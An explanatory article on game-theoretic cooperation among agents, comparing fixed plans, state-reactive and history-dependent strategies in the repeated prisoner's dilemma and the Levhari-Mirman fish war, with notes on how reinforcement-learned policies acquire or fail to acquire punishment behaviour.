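# Cooperation among AI agents with fixed plans and with responses to observed actions

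## What it means for agents to commit to a plan or to respond

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each agent's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The agents, also called players, may be people, firms, states or computer programs. One of the field's oldest problems is explaining when agents that each pursue their own payoff will cooperate, meaning act in a way that leaves all of them better off. Agents can commit to a plan in advance and carry it out whatever happens. They can also watch one another and respond as they go. Cooperation among agents with fixed plans may break down once they can respond, while in other settings cooperation lasts only because they can. The outcome depends on what the agents can observe, what they can bind themselves to and, if they learned their behaviour, which partners they learned it with.

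### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case is a game in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives 2. If both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the cooperator 0. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use these payoffs in *CoopEval*, a benchmark that puts language models into games of this kind, and point out that cooperating amounts to giving up 1 so that the other agent gains 2. An agent therefore receives 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, and game theorists say that defection strictly dominates. Two agents who both reason this way receive 1 each, when they could have received 2 each by cooperating.

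The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry traces the game to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it one hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners and their sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

In the repeated game, the same two agents meet again after each round with a continuation probability δ, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or five when δ = 0.8. At that δ, an agent that receives 2 in every round can expect a total of 2/(1 − δ) = 10, and an agent that receives 1 in every round can expect 5. The same totals apply to a game that never ends but in which the agent values each round at δ times the one before, which is why economists treat δ as a discount factor. The agents do not know which round is the last. If they did, neither would have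 a reason to cooperate in it, since nothing could follow. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before that, and so on back to the start.

### Plans, states and histories

Strategies in the repeated game differ in how much information they use. A *fixed plan* is a sequence of actions that the agent chooses before play and carries out regardless of what it observes. Under a *state-reactive strategy*, the agent's action depends only on the current state of the world, such as the size of a shared stock. Under a *history-dependent strategy*, it can depend on everything observed so far, including who did what. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, in which the agent cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. Another is the *trigger strategy*, in which the agent cooperates until someone deviates and punishes afterwards.

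To see the differences, suppose agents A and B play the prisoner's dilemma and share a stock of ten units that does not grow back. Each defection removes one unit. In round 1, A cooperates and B unexpectedly defects, but B cooperates from then on. The table shows A's moves in the next three rounds, and the moves A would have made if B had always cooperated and a storm had destroyed one unit instead.

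| A's strategy | A's rule | Rounds 2 to 4 after B's defection | Rounds 2 to 4 after a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Always cooperate | cooperate, cooperate, cooperate | cooperate, cooperate, cooperate |
| State-reactive | Cooperate only while the stock is at ten | defect, defect, defect | defect, defect, defect |
| Tit-for-tat (history-dependent) | Copy B's last move | defect, cooperate, cooperate | cooperate, cooperate, cooperate |
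| Trigger (history-dependent) | Cooperate until someone defects, then always defect | defect, defect, defect | cooperate, cooperate, cooperate |

With the state-reactive rule, A cannot tell whether the stock is low because another agent defected or because of bad weather. The plain repeated prisoner's dilemma has no stock to react to, so there the rule becomes a fixed plan. Some researchers include last round's moves in the "state". Tit-for-tat is a history-dependent strategy under either definition, because it responds to another agent's act.

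Hungerländer (2008), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, defines these classes by what an agent knows at each stage: only the initial state ("open-loop"), only the latest state ("feedback"), or all the states so far ("closed-loop"). Cohen and Jian (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Closed- and Open-Loop Linear-Quadratic N-Player Differential Games*, instead use "closed-loop" for rules that react to the current state alone.

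A single agent in a predictable world does equally well by fixing a plan or by responding to what it observes, because it can compute the best sequence of actions at the start and observing the state will only confirm what it worked out. *A Preview of Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories in Racing Scenarios* (2023) states that with several agents whose interests are not strictly opposed, the two kinds of strategy generally lead to different outcomes even when nothing unforeseen happens. This is because an agent considering a deviation has to ask how the others would respond, and agents with fixed plans would not respond at all. When each agent is one of very many, unlike in a two-agent game, its deviation may be too small to provoke a response that matters. Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players*, investigated when this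 intuition is right, and Cohen and Jian prove for one class of games that the difference vanishes as the number of agents grows, provided the coupling between them weakens fast enough.

### Committed to actions or committed to a rule

A "pre-committed" agent may have bound itself to particular actions, such as cooperating in rounds 1, 2 and 3, or to a rule under which its actions may depend on what the other agent does. For example, an agent that installs tit-for-tat before play and cannot remove it is fully committed, yet it responds to every move the other agent makes.

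Tewolde and colleagues define a strategy as specifying an action for every decision point at which the agent might have to act, whether or not play reaches it. This definition makes the difference between fixed plans and responses easy to miss, because an agent chooses even the most reactive strategy in advance. The difference is in how much the strategy must specify. Over three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, there are 8 fixed plans, since the agent has two choices in each round. A history-dependent strategy must specify an action at the start, after each of the 4 possible outcomes of round 1, and after each of the 16 possible outcomes of rounds 1 and 2 together. That makes 21 decisions with two choices each, or 2,097,152 possible strategies without randomisation.

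Committing to an action does little for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If A visibly commits to cooperating in a single round, B's best reply is to defect and get a payoff of 3. Tewolde and colleagues therefore leave this kind of commitment, known as Stackelberg leadership, off their list of mechanisms that can resolve such dilemmas. But if A makes a binding promise to cooperate *if B does*, B loses something by defecting. A separate theory covers such conditional commitments, including those made by programs that can read one another's code.

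An agent can also choose a rule in advance and still be able to abandon it later. A treaty or a production schedule may hold an agent to its plan even when the agent can see that the plan has gone wrong. Without such a constraint, the agent will reconsider, and we have to ask whether it would still want to follow its strategy.

### What "stable" can mean

The basic test is whether the agents' strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. If u_i is agent i's payoff, s_i is its strategy and s_−i is the other agents' strategies, then u_i(s_i, s_−i) ≥ u_i(s′_i, s_−i) must hold for every agent i and every alternative strategy s′_i. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

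A well-known gap in this test is that it checks whether any agent would gain by leaving the path of play, but not whether the threats that keep agents on it are credible. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and each round is more likely than not to be followed by another. Neither gains by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If A defects once by mistake, B defects in the next round, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. The roles swap in the round after that, and the two keep alternating. From its first retaliation on, B receives 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. If B ignored the mistake, it would receive 2 in every round, which is a higher expected total, so B has no reason to carry out its threat to retaliate.

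A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* requires the strategies to remain best replies after every possible history, including histories that would not occur if the agents followed them. Two trigger strategies can meet this requirement, because both agents defect for good after a defection, and defecting is the best reply to an agent that always defects. The rule that Tewolde and colleagues use counts the agent's own defections as well as the other's. If it counted only the other's, an agent that defected by mistake would return to cooperating and receive 0 in the next round, when it could have received 1 by defecting. Trigger strategies do not meet the requirement in every game. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) gives a game in which two trigger strategies are in equilibrium only until an agent deviates. Permanent defection is always subgame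 perfect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because it repeats the equilibrium of the single round after every history.

Work on dynamic games makes a similar distinction between plans. Hungerländer calls a solution *weakly time consistent* if the rest of it still solves the rest of the game when everyone has followed it so far, and *strongly time consistent* if this holds whatever anyone did before. Fixed plans usually aren't strongly time consistent. *CorleoneGame* (2026), a software library of games from biology, explains that if a disturbance moves the state off its planned path, the rest of an equilibrium schedule may not be an equilibrium from there.

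According to the same work, such results do not establish a third kind of stability, which is resistance to invasion by other strategies under natural selection. Cooperation is stable in this sense if it survives when successful strategies spread by copying, selection or further learning. With δ = 0.8, consider a population in which some agents play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Two tit-for-tat players earn 10 each, and two defectors earn 5 each. When the types meet, the defector earns 7 and the tit-for-tat player 4. If agents meet at random, tit-for-tat does better on average and takes over when it makes up more than a quarter of the population, but does worse and dies out when it makes up less. Defectors can return even after tit-for-tat has taken over. Agents that cooperate unconditionally also earn 10 in a population of tit-for-tat players, so selection does not remove them,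 and if enough of them accumulate, defectors can invade again.

### Why fixed plans lead to defection

Suppose both agents are limited to fixed plans, observe nothing once play begins, and have no outside party to enforce an agreement about which plans to choose. In any round, defecting gives A 1 more than cooperating does: 3 rather than 2 if B cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if B defects. Since B's sequence of moves is fixed, A's move in round t has no effect on any other round, so switching from cooperation to defection in that round raises A's expected total by δ^(t−1), the probability that the round takes place. A should therefore defect in every round, and the same reasoning applies to B, so the only Nash equilibrium in fixed plans is permanent defection by both agents.

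This argument does not depend on the size of δ. At δ = 0.99 the agents can expect a hundred rounds together, and each earns 100 less in total than it would if both cooperated, yet neither can do better by changing only its own plan. Letting just one agent respond does not help either. If A's sequence is fixed, B does best by defecting in every round, however much it can observe, and A can do no better against constant defection than to defect too.

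Cooperation by fixed plans therefore requires either something outside the game, such as enforcement, or a different game. A fine of more than 1 for each defection would make cooperation the better choice in every round. The argument also relies on the assumption that a move in one round does not affect the payoffs of later rounds. This assumption is false when agents draw on a common resource, because what one agent takes today is not available tomorrow.

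### Strategies that come from training

Game theorists usually assume that agents choose their strategies with full knowledge of the game. An AI system more often acquires its strategy by reinforcement learning, in which it acts and receives numerical rewards, and a training procedure makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The result is a *policy*, a rule (usually a neural network) that determines the agent's next action from what it has observed. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) identifies a policy with what game theorists call a behavioural strategy. The network's inputs limit which class the policy can belong to. If the only input is the round number, the network can produce only a fixed plan. To punish a defector, it needs some record of what its co-player, the other agent in the game, has done.

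However, a policy need not be an equilibrium strategy. One difficulty is that the usual training methods treat the co-player as part of a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán notes that this is correct when the other agents' policies are frozen but fails when they are learning too. An agent trained this way is called a *naive learner*. It will also learn to defect as long as its co-player does not respond to its actions, because defecting then earns it 1 more in every round, as the previous section showed.

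The other difficulty is that agents trained to cooperate get little practice at punishing defection. Garrido-Merchán observes that subgame perfection is the same requirement as the principle of optimality in reinforcement learning, under which a policy must choose well from every situation onwards. But training only shapes behaviour in situations that arise in it. If two agents almost always cooperate, and each defects at random in one round out of a hundred, only about 2 percent of rounds contain a defection. Designers also commonly reduce this random exploration as training goes on. The network will still produce some action after a defection, but rewards will have had little influence on which one. If the agents become less disposed to punish during this phase, their rewards will hardly change until they meet a co-player that exploits this.

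Economists have described a closely related problem. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define a *self-confirming equilibrium* as one in which each player does the best it can given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. *Self Confirming Equilibrium and Lucas Critique* calls an objectively false belief a "superstition", and explains that one about unplayed moves can last because nobody observes the events that would refute it. Two agents might cooperate because each expects a punishment that the other would never deliver, or defect forever because neither has found out that the other would have reciprocated cooperation. An agent that experiments with a single defection will learn how its co-player responds, but not what would happen if it failed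 to punish a defection by its co-player, which is a step further from ordinary play.

Agents may still learn to punish defection. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) identifies three rules that look back one round and are optimal against a copy of themselves, and so could be resting points for two learners. They are permanent defection, the trigger strategy, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Tit-for-tat is not among them. (With the payoffs used here, win-stay, lose-shift is not quite optimal against itself, because a defection gains 1 now and loses 1 in the next round, which may not take place.) Whether training reaches such a point is a separate question, and the answer may depend on whether the agents make frequent mistakes or train with co-players that defect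 often enough to make punishment worth learning. Watching two agents cooperate doesn't show whether they have learned to punish, because pairs that would punish and pairs that wouldn't behave identically until someone defects. Researchers therefore use a *forced-deviation test*, in which they override one agent's choice to make it defect for a single round and record how the other responds.

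## Game theory of shared resources, where reacting can undo cooperation

In a standard model of agents sharing a stock of fish, water or timber, agents with fixed plans manage the stock as well as a single owner would, while agents that react to its size overuse it. Fixed plans therefore need not lead to defection when agents share a resource, even though they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, built the model with international disputes over fishing rights in mind. Two agents fish from one stock. If the stock is x at the start of a round and the agents catch c₁ and c₂, the next round starts with a stock of (x − c₁ − c₂)^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. A small remainder multiplies faster than a large one. With α = 0.5, 0.16 left in the water grows to 0.4, and 0.64 grows to 0.8. An agent's payoff in each round is the logarithm of its own catch,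 so an extra fish is worth less to an agent that already has many, and the discount factor is again δ. The agents affect each other only through the stock, a link that Levhari and Mirman call a "dynamic externality".

*Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) compares the outcomes of this game under fixed plans, state-reactive strategies and trigger strategies. The working paper became an article in the *Journal of Bioeconomics* in 2006. It contains no numerical example, so the figures below for particular values of α and δ were calculated separately from its model. Unless stated otherwise, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. The agents know the game fully and compute their strategies, so they have no training partners.

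### The best use of the stock

Suppose the two agents manage the stock jointly and split every catch equally. Let c be each agent's catch in this round, c′ its catch in the next, and y the amount they leave in the water. If one agent catches slightly less today, it loses 1/c in payoff per unit, which is the slope of the logarithm. Each unit left in the water adds αy^(α−1) units to the next stock. The agent can catch this increase in the next round, where it is worth 1/c′ per unit, discounted by δ, and the stock then returns to its old path. At the optimum such a shift brings no gain:

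1/c = δ × αy^(α−1) × 1/c′

Suppose the agents leave the same share s of the stock in every round. Then y = sx and the next stock is y^α, so each agent catches (1 − s)x/2 now and (1 − s)y^α/2 in the next round. Putting these catches into the condition gives 1/x = αδ/y, so s = αδ.

In the example, the agents each catch 0.275 of the stock and leave 0.45 of it. The stock x settles where x = (0.45x)^0.5, at x = 0.45, and each agent then catches about 0.124 per round.

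### Fixed catches lead to the same outcome

Suppose instead that each agent pursues only its own payoff. Before play, each commits to how much it will catch in each round. Both observe only the initial stock.

If agent A leaves an extra unit in the water today, the next stock is larger by αy^(α−1). B's catch is fixed in advance, so B takes none of the increase and A can catch all of it. A and B therefore each face the same condition as a joint manager, and in the symmetric equilibrium they leave a fraction αδ of the stock, as in the joint optimum. Overfishing doesn't benefit A either, because B won't reduce its catches to help the stock recover, and A would have to make up the whole shortfall by catching less later.

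Amir and Nannerup call this result surprising at first. They write that it holds for other payoff and growth functions and for agents that differ from each other, but not when agents also affect each other through a market. For example, if a larger total catch lowers the price of fish, each agent will ignore the loss it causes the other in the current round, and a fixed list does not prevent that.

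The lists must also contain amounts, not percentages. An agent that commits itself to catching 27.5 percent of whatever stock it finds is still reacting to the stock, so it takes part of whatever its co-player saves. Neither agent has to be generous, but they must agree on how to divide the catch, because any constant division of the same total satisfies both agents' conditions. If A's list contains two thirds of the total in every round and B's contains one third, neither can gain by changing only its own list. But if both lists contain two thirds, the stock runs out.

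### Reacting to the stock leads to overfishing

Now let both agents observe the stock at the start of every round and choose their catch accordingly. They don't remember earlier rounds, and nothing binds them. Suppose B catches a share λ of whatever stock it finds. If A leaves an extra unit in the water, B will take λ of the resulting increase, and A can recover only the remaining 1 − λ without pushing the stock below its old path. A's condition becomes:

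1/c = δ × αy^(α−1) × (1 − λ) × 1/c′

The same substitution now gives s = αδ(1 − λ). In a symmetric equilibrium, the two agents take equal amounts and leave a fraction s, so λ = (1 − s)/2. Solving the two equations gives s = αδ/(2 − αδ), which matches the formula Amir and Nannerup derive by dynamic programming.

In the example, agents that react leave 0.29 of the stock in the water instead of 0.45, and each catches 0.355 of it instead of 0.275. Starting from a stock of 0.45, each agent catches 0.160 in the first round and 0.128 in the second, both more than the 0.124 it would catch each round under fixed plans. Its catch then falls below that level, to 0.115 in the third round, 0.109 in the fourth, and about 0.103 in the long run.

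The cause is that each agent knows the other will take part of whatever it saves. Neither is punishing the other or mistaken about anything. B's rule of fishing more when there are more fish is sensible on its own, but it means that B takes 35 percent of what A saves, and A's rule does the same to B.

Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that multiplies by a constant factor a in each round, where the difference can decide whether the resource survives. Agents with fixed plans then leave a share δ of the stock and state-reactive agents leave δ/(2 − δ), or 0.90 and 0.82 in the example. If a = 1.15, the stock grows by 3.5 percent per round in one case and shrinks by about 6 percent in the other. (The working paper prints the two growth equations the wrong way round.)

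### Remembering the past can restore cooperation

Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let the agents in the fish war remember earlier catches. The agents observe the stock and one another's catches, and again have no binding agreement. They can now use trigger strategies, in which each agent catches 0.275 of the stock as long as both have always done so. If either deviates, both switch permanently to the state-reactive equilibrium.

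An agent gains by deviating only if doing so raises its total discounted payoff. From any stock x, that total is log(x)/(1 − αδ) plus a constant that depends on how the two agents play. If both keep to the optimum, the constant is about −19.44. If A deviates while B still catches 0.275 of the stock, A does best to catch 0.399 of it. Both agents then switch to state-reactive play, and A's constant is about −20.27. A therefore does better by keeping to the optimum, and this holds at every stock size because the term in x is the same in both cases. The threat to switch is also credible, because the state-reactive strategies are an equilibrium from every stock the agents might have.

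If the agents react to the state from the start, the constant is −20.48. Each agent's catch would have to be about 11 percent larger in every round to make up the difference from the optimum.

| Strategies | What the agents observe | What binds them | Share of stock left | Long-run catch per agent | Constant in the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plans | Initial stock only | Their lists of catches | 0.45 | 0.124 | −19.44 |
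| State-reactive | Current stock | Nothing | 0.29 | 0.103 | −20.48 |
| Trigger | Stock and past catches | Nothing | 0.45 | 0.124 | −19.44 |

Trigger strategies support the optimum only when δ log(2 − αδ) − (1 − δ) log(1 + αδ) − δ(1 − α) log 2 ≥ 0. (The working paper has 1 − αδ in the second logarithm, which must be a misprint, since comparing the two payoffs directly gives 1 + αδ.) With α = 0.5, the condition requires a δ of at least about 0.55, so fairly impatient agents can still cooperate. If the condition fails, triggers may still support an outcome between the optimum and the state-reactive outcome.

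Amir and Nannerup describe the relation between information and efficiency as U-shaped. The agents do best when they observe nothing after the start, worst when they observe only the stock, and better again when they also remember who did what. Efficiency is less certain with full memory than with no observation, though, because trigger strategies allow cooperation but don't rule out worse outcomes. Agents that remember everything can still play the state-reactive equilibrium forever.

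Another weakness of permanent punishment is that, after a deviation, both agents would be better off if they agreed to forget it and start again. An agent that expects such an agreement has less to fear from deviating. Cave therefore also looks for equilibria that are "renegotiation proof". He concludes that threats can make both agents better off, but that repeated or severe defections limit how much cooperation is possible.

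### Punishing when nobody knows who overfished

With two agents, each can work out the other's catch from the stock and its own catch, but with three or more, an agent that sees a low stock can tell only that someone took too much. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* (Tarui, Mason and colleagues, 2006) studies this case in a model where fish cost more to catch as they become scarcer. The agents observe the stock at the beginning and end of each round, so they know the total catch but not how much each of the others took.

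Tarui and colleagues propose a strategy that punishes everyone. In normal times, each of the N agents takes 1/N of the best total catch. If a round ends with less stock than this would leave, all agents fish so heavily in the next round that they make a loss. If the stock then ends at exactly the level the punishment prescribes, they return to cooperation and the stock recovers. Otherwise the punishment begins again. An agent accepts the loss because it leads back to profitable fishing, whereas deviating restarts the punishment. The punishment is set so that the loss exactly cancels the later profits, which leaves each agent with a total profit of zero from the start of the punishment onward. No credible punishment can be harsher, since an agent can always secure zero by not fishing.

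Tarui and colleagues show that this strategy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for certain combinations of discount factor, growth rate, price and number of agents. In their numerical example, cooperation is easier to sustain with four agents than with three, possibly because each agent needs to contribute less to the punishment. In larger groups it becomes harder again, as each agent's share of the cooperative catch shrinks.

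These agents react only to the stock, but their strategies still depend on history because they compare the current stock with what last round's stock should have become. An agent with no memory cannot make this comparison. The comparison also relies on the model having no randomness. If storms could also reduce the stock, the agents would sometimes punish one another for losses that none of them caused.

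### Why a fixed plan may not last

All three outcomes in the fish war remain Nash equilibria even if the agents may use any strategy, though allowing richer strategies also adds new equilibria. If B is sure to keep to a fixed list of catches and nothing unexpected happens, A can predict everything that affects it, so it does as well with its own fixed list as with a strategy that responds to the stock. Similarly, if B reacts only to the stock, A gains nothing by remembering the past.

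Suppose, however, that the stock has settled at 0.45 and each list prescribes a catch of about 0.124 in every round. A storm then reduces the stock to 0.40. If both agents carry on as planned, the stock falls to 0.39 in the next round, then to 0.38, 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 and 0.23, which is less than the two planned catches combined. A much smaller loss would end the same way, only later. Near a stock of 0.45, each missing fish means about 1.11 fewer fish in the next round, so a shortfall grows unless someone catches less. An agent that foresees this will want to change its list, so the lists are not best replies after the storm, and the fixed-plan equilibrium is not subgame perfect.

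Hungerländer uses two degrees of time consistency from the control theorist Tamer Başar. The fixed-plan equilibrium is weakly time consistent because, as long as everyone has kept to the plan, any improvement to the rest of a list would also have improved the original list. It isn't strongly time consistent, as the storm shows, but the state-reactive equilibrium is. Amir and Nannerup write that the fixed-plan equilibrium of the fish war is subgame perfect because it coincides with the joint optimum. But this argument covers only restarts from stocks on the planned path, so it establishes only weak time consistency.

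Cooperation through fixed plans therefore depends on what commits the agents to those plans. If they can revise their plans whenever they observe the stock, they are using state-reactive or history-dependent strategies, even if they announced fixed plans at the start.

### How long the commitment lasts

An agent may be able to commit to a plan for a limited time, such as a fishing season or the term of a contract. Reinganum and Stokey (1981), in *Oligopoly Extraction of a Nonrenewable Common Property Resource*, make this "period of commitment" a central question in a model of firms extracting a resource, such as oil, from a common deposit. They ask which strategies are appropriate for analysing such extraction, since any analysis must assume how long the firms' choices bind them.

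The effect is easy to calculate in the fish war. Suppose both agents observe the stock only once every k rounds and each time fix their catches for the next k rounds, called a commitment period. When k = 1, this is the state-reactive game, and when k is infinite, it is the game in fixed plans. The following table gives the share of the stock that the agents leave in each round of a commitment period.

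| Length of commitment | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.290 | | | | |
| 2 rounds | 0.388 | 0.290 | | | |
| 5 rounds | 0.445 | 0.438 | 0.424 | 0.388 | 0.290 |

Early in a long commitment period, the agents fish almost as they would in the joint optimum, because for several rounds neither can react to what the other saves. In the last round, they overfish exactly as they would with no commitment, because the other agent is about to observe the stock again and take its share of any increase. Longer periods make these last rounds less frequent but don't eliminate them. They also leave the agents unable to respond to a storm for longer. The calculation omits this drawback because it assumes the stock grows without random variation.

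Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could have each fishing company commit to a list of catches for a whole period, without negotiating with the others, and pay a penalty for departing from it. They argue that no company would gain by departing alone, whereas a company with an ordinary quota usually gains by exceeding it. This contrast seems overdrawn. A quota that fixed the right tonnage for every future round would give a company the same incentives as its own list. The temptation to exceed a quota returns when authorities adjust quotas to the stock, because the other companies then share the losses from one company's overfishing. Authorities do adjust quotas, as Amir and Nannerup note, using biological studies of the actual stock. They have good reason to, since catches fixed in advance don't allow for the effects of a storm. Amir and Nannerup themselves restrict the proposal to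 settings in which uncertainty plays no role.

Janani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games*, study games in which an agent may observe some of the others but not the rest, and this can change from one time step to the next. In the earlier work they describe, all agents switch together between observing the state and not observing it. They represent each agent's decision at each step as a separate optimisation problem and link two problems whenever one agent will see the result of the other's choice. For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, this gives a system of equations for the Nash equilibrium. Everyone must know from the start who will observe whom.

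Janani and colleagues offer a method of calculation and don't ask whether partial observation helps agents cooperate, but the fish war gives some idea of what to expect. A has less reason to save fish because B observes the stock and reacts to it. If only B could see the stock, B would still take part of whatever A left in the water, but A's catches wouldn't change in response to what B left. Hiding the stock from one agent would therefore protect the other's savings.

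### When the two kinds of equilibrium agree

According to Amir and Nannerup, there is no general result on whether fixed plans or state-reactive strategies give agents higher payoffs. Fixed plans do better in some games, state-reactive strategies do better in others, and in some the choice makes no difference.

In *A Class of Differential Games Where the Closed-Loop and Open-Loop Nash Equilibria Coincide*, Reinganum (1980) identifies a class of continuous-time games in which the equilibrium strategies depend only on time, even though the agents are free to react to the state. The equilibrium with reactions is therefore also an equilibrium in fixed plans. Pollution can work like this. If every extra tonne in a lake does the same damage however much is already there, measuring the lake gives a factory no reason to change its emissions, so it follows the same schedule whether or not it can react.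 The factories still don't cooperate under either equilibrium, because each ignores the damage it does to the others and so emits too much.

In the fish war, adding agents widens the gap between the fixed-plan and state-reactive equilibria, because the total reaction grows even though each agent's reaction shrinks. This contradicts the intuition, which Fudenberg and Levine examine, that the two equilibria should agree when there are many agents because reactions to one small agent hardly matter. With n agents, the fixed-plan equilibrium still leaves αδ of the stock, because each agent can still recover everything it saves. The state-reactive equilibrium leaves αδ/(n − (n − 1)αδ), which in the example is 0.29 with two agents, 0.076 with ten and 0.008 with a hundred. When one of the hundred agents leaves an extra fish in the water, each of the others reacts very little, but together they take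 98 percent of the increase.

Cohen and Jian prove the opposite for games without a shared stock. Each of their N agents has its own state, such as its position, which depends only on its own actions and random shocks. The agents influence one another through their costs, for instance because each wants to stay close to the others. Because these games involve chance, an "open-loop" plan, which is chosen at the start, may respond to random shocks but does not respond when another agent deviates.

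Cohen and Jian's proof starts from a reference game in which no cost depends on a combination of two agents' states. Each agent's equilibrium strategy then depends only on its own state, so no agent reacts to another and the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. They then let the costs differ from this reference game by at most ε and show that the mean-square gap between the two equilibria is at most K·N³·ε², where N is the number of agents and K does not depend on N. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/N², the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. If ε shrinks only in proportion to 1/N, the bound grows with N and no longer shows that the gap is small. For the bound to be useful, the interactions must therefore weaken considerably faster than the number of agents increases. They do not in the fish war, because all the agents draw on the same stock.

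## Game theory of repeated encounters, where reacting can sustain cooperation

Agents with fixed plans defect in every round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however long they expect to play. Agents that observe each other's moves can do better, because each can make its future cooperation depend on what the other does now. Trigger strategies also sustained cooperation in the fish war, but there the agents affected each other through the fish stock as well. The prisoner's dilemma has no stock, so any cooperation has to come from the agents' memory of each other's past moves.

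Unless stated otherwise, the agents in this section see every past move correctly, are not bound to their strategies, and work out those strategies from full knowledge of the game, without training partners. The payoffs are again 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one agent defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that cooperates therefore lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does, which simplifies most of the calculations.

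### How likely the next round must be

Suppose both agents play the trigger strategy, so that a single defection leads to permanent defection by both. If A always cooperates, it can expect a total of 2/(1 − δ). If it defects now, it receives 3 in this round and 1 in every later round, which comes to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

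The numerator is what A gains by defecting once, and the denominator is its payoff in that round minus its payoff in a round of punishment. With δ = 0.8, A can expect 10 from cooperating and 7 from defecting. With δ = 0.4, it can expect 3.33 from cooperating and 3.67 from defecting, so it defects.

No other strategy sustains constant cooperation at a lower δ. An agent can always secure 1 per round by defecting, so no punishment can be harsher than permanent defection. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give an example of a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. When δ is below 1/2, the game's only equilibrium is defection in every round, but when δ is exactly 1/2, it has many others.

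### The folk theorem

The *folk theorem* extends this reasoning to other games and other divisions of the gains. An agent's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it plays its best response. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1. According to the theorem, sufficiently patient agents can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each of them more than its minimax payoff. In the simplest proof, the agents follow an agreed path of play, and if one deviates, the others hold it to its minimax payoff forever.

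This establishes a Nash equilibrium, but the threat may not be credible, because punishing can hurt the punisher more than the deviator. In Friedman's version of the theorem, the threat is only a return to an equilibrium of the single round, which no agent has a reason to leave. This version covers payoffs above those of that equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium and minimax payoffs are both 1, so Friedman's version covers every payoff above the minimax.

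Fudenberg and Maskin prove the general result for subgame-perfect equilibria. If one of two agents deviates, each holds the other to its minimax payoff for a set number of rounds, and then both return to the agreed path. If either breaks off the punishment, it starts again. The punishment that Tarui and colleagues propose for fisheries works much the same way.

With three or more agents, there may be no combination of actions that punishes all of them at once. The other agents must then punish a deviator and afterwards receive slightly more than before as a reward. This is possible only if the agents' payoffs can vary independently enough, a condition that Fudenberg and Maskin call "full dimensionality". They give an example without it, a game in which three agents always receive the same payoff. Each agent's minimax payoff is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff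 below 1/4, because the agents cannot hurt one of the three without hurting themselves equally.

The folk theorem establishes which outcomes are possible, but not which of them will occur. Suppose A defects in two rounds out of five and B cooperates in all of them. A then averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2, both above 1, so patient agents can sustain this unequal arrangement too. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every δ, so even agents as patient and observant as the theorem requires may never cooperate.

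### Trigger, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift

Tit-for-tat won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament of strategies proposed by theorists. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* recounts that later candidates for the best strategy were a more forgiving version and then win-stay, lose-shift. Each of the three cooperates with a copy of itself as long as neither defects, so they differ in how they respond to a defection.

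An agent that cooperates against tit-for-tat gives up 1 now and receives 2 more in the next round, if there is one, because the other agent copies its move. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if 2δ ≥ 1, so tit-for-tat, like the trigger strategy, is a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2. But this calculation is the same after every history, so if δ is above 1/2, a tit-for-tat player would do better by not retaliating, as in the earlier example of a mistaken defection. Tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only at δ = 1/2, where the agent does equally well with either move.

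Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 2 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0, so it cooperates whenever both agents made the same move in the last round. If one of two such agents defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. For every δ below 1, this penalty is smaller than the gain from defecting, so an agent does better by defecting.

Win-stay, lose-shift fails here because of the payoffs. In general, one round of mutual defection deters a deviation only if δ is at least the gain from defecting divided by the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Here that ratio is 1. If mutual cooperation were worth 2.5, the ratio would be 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, and win-stay, lose-shift would be an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/3.

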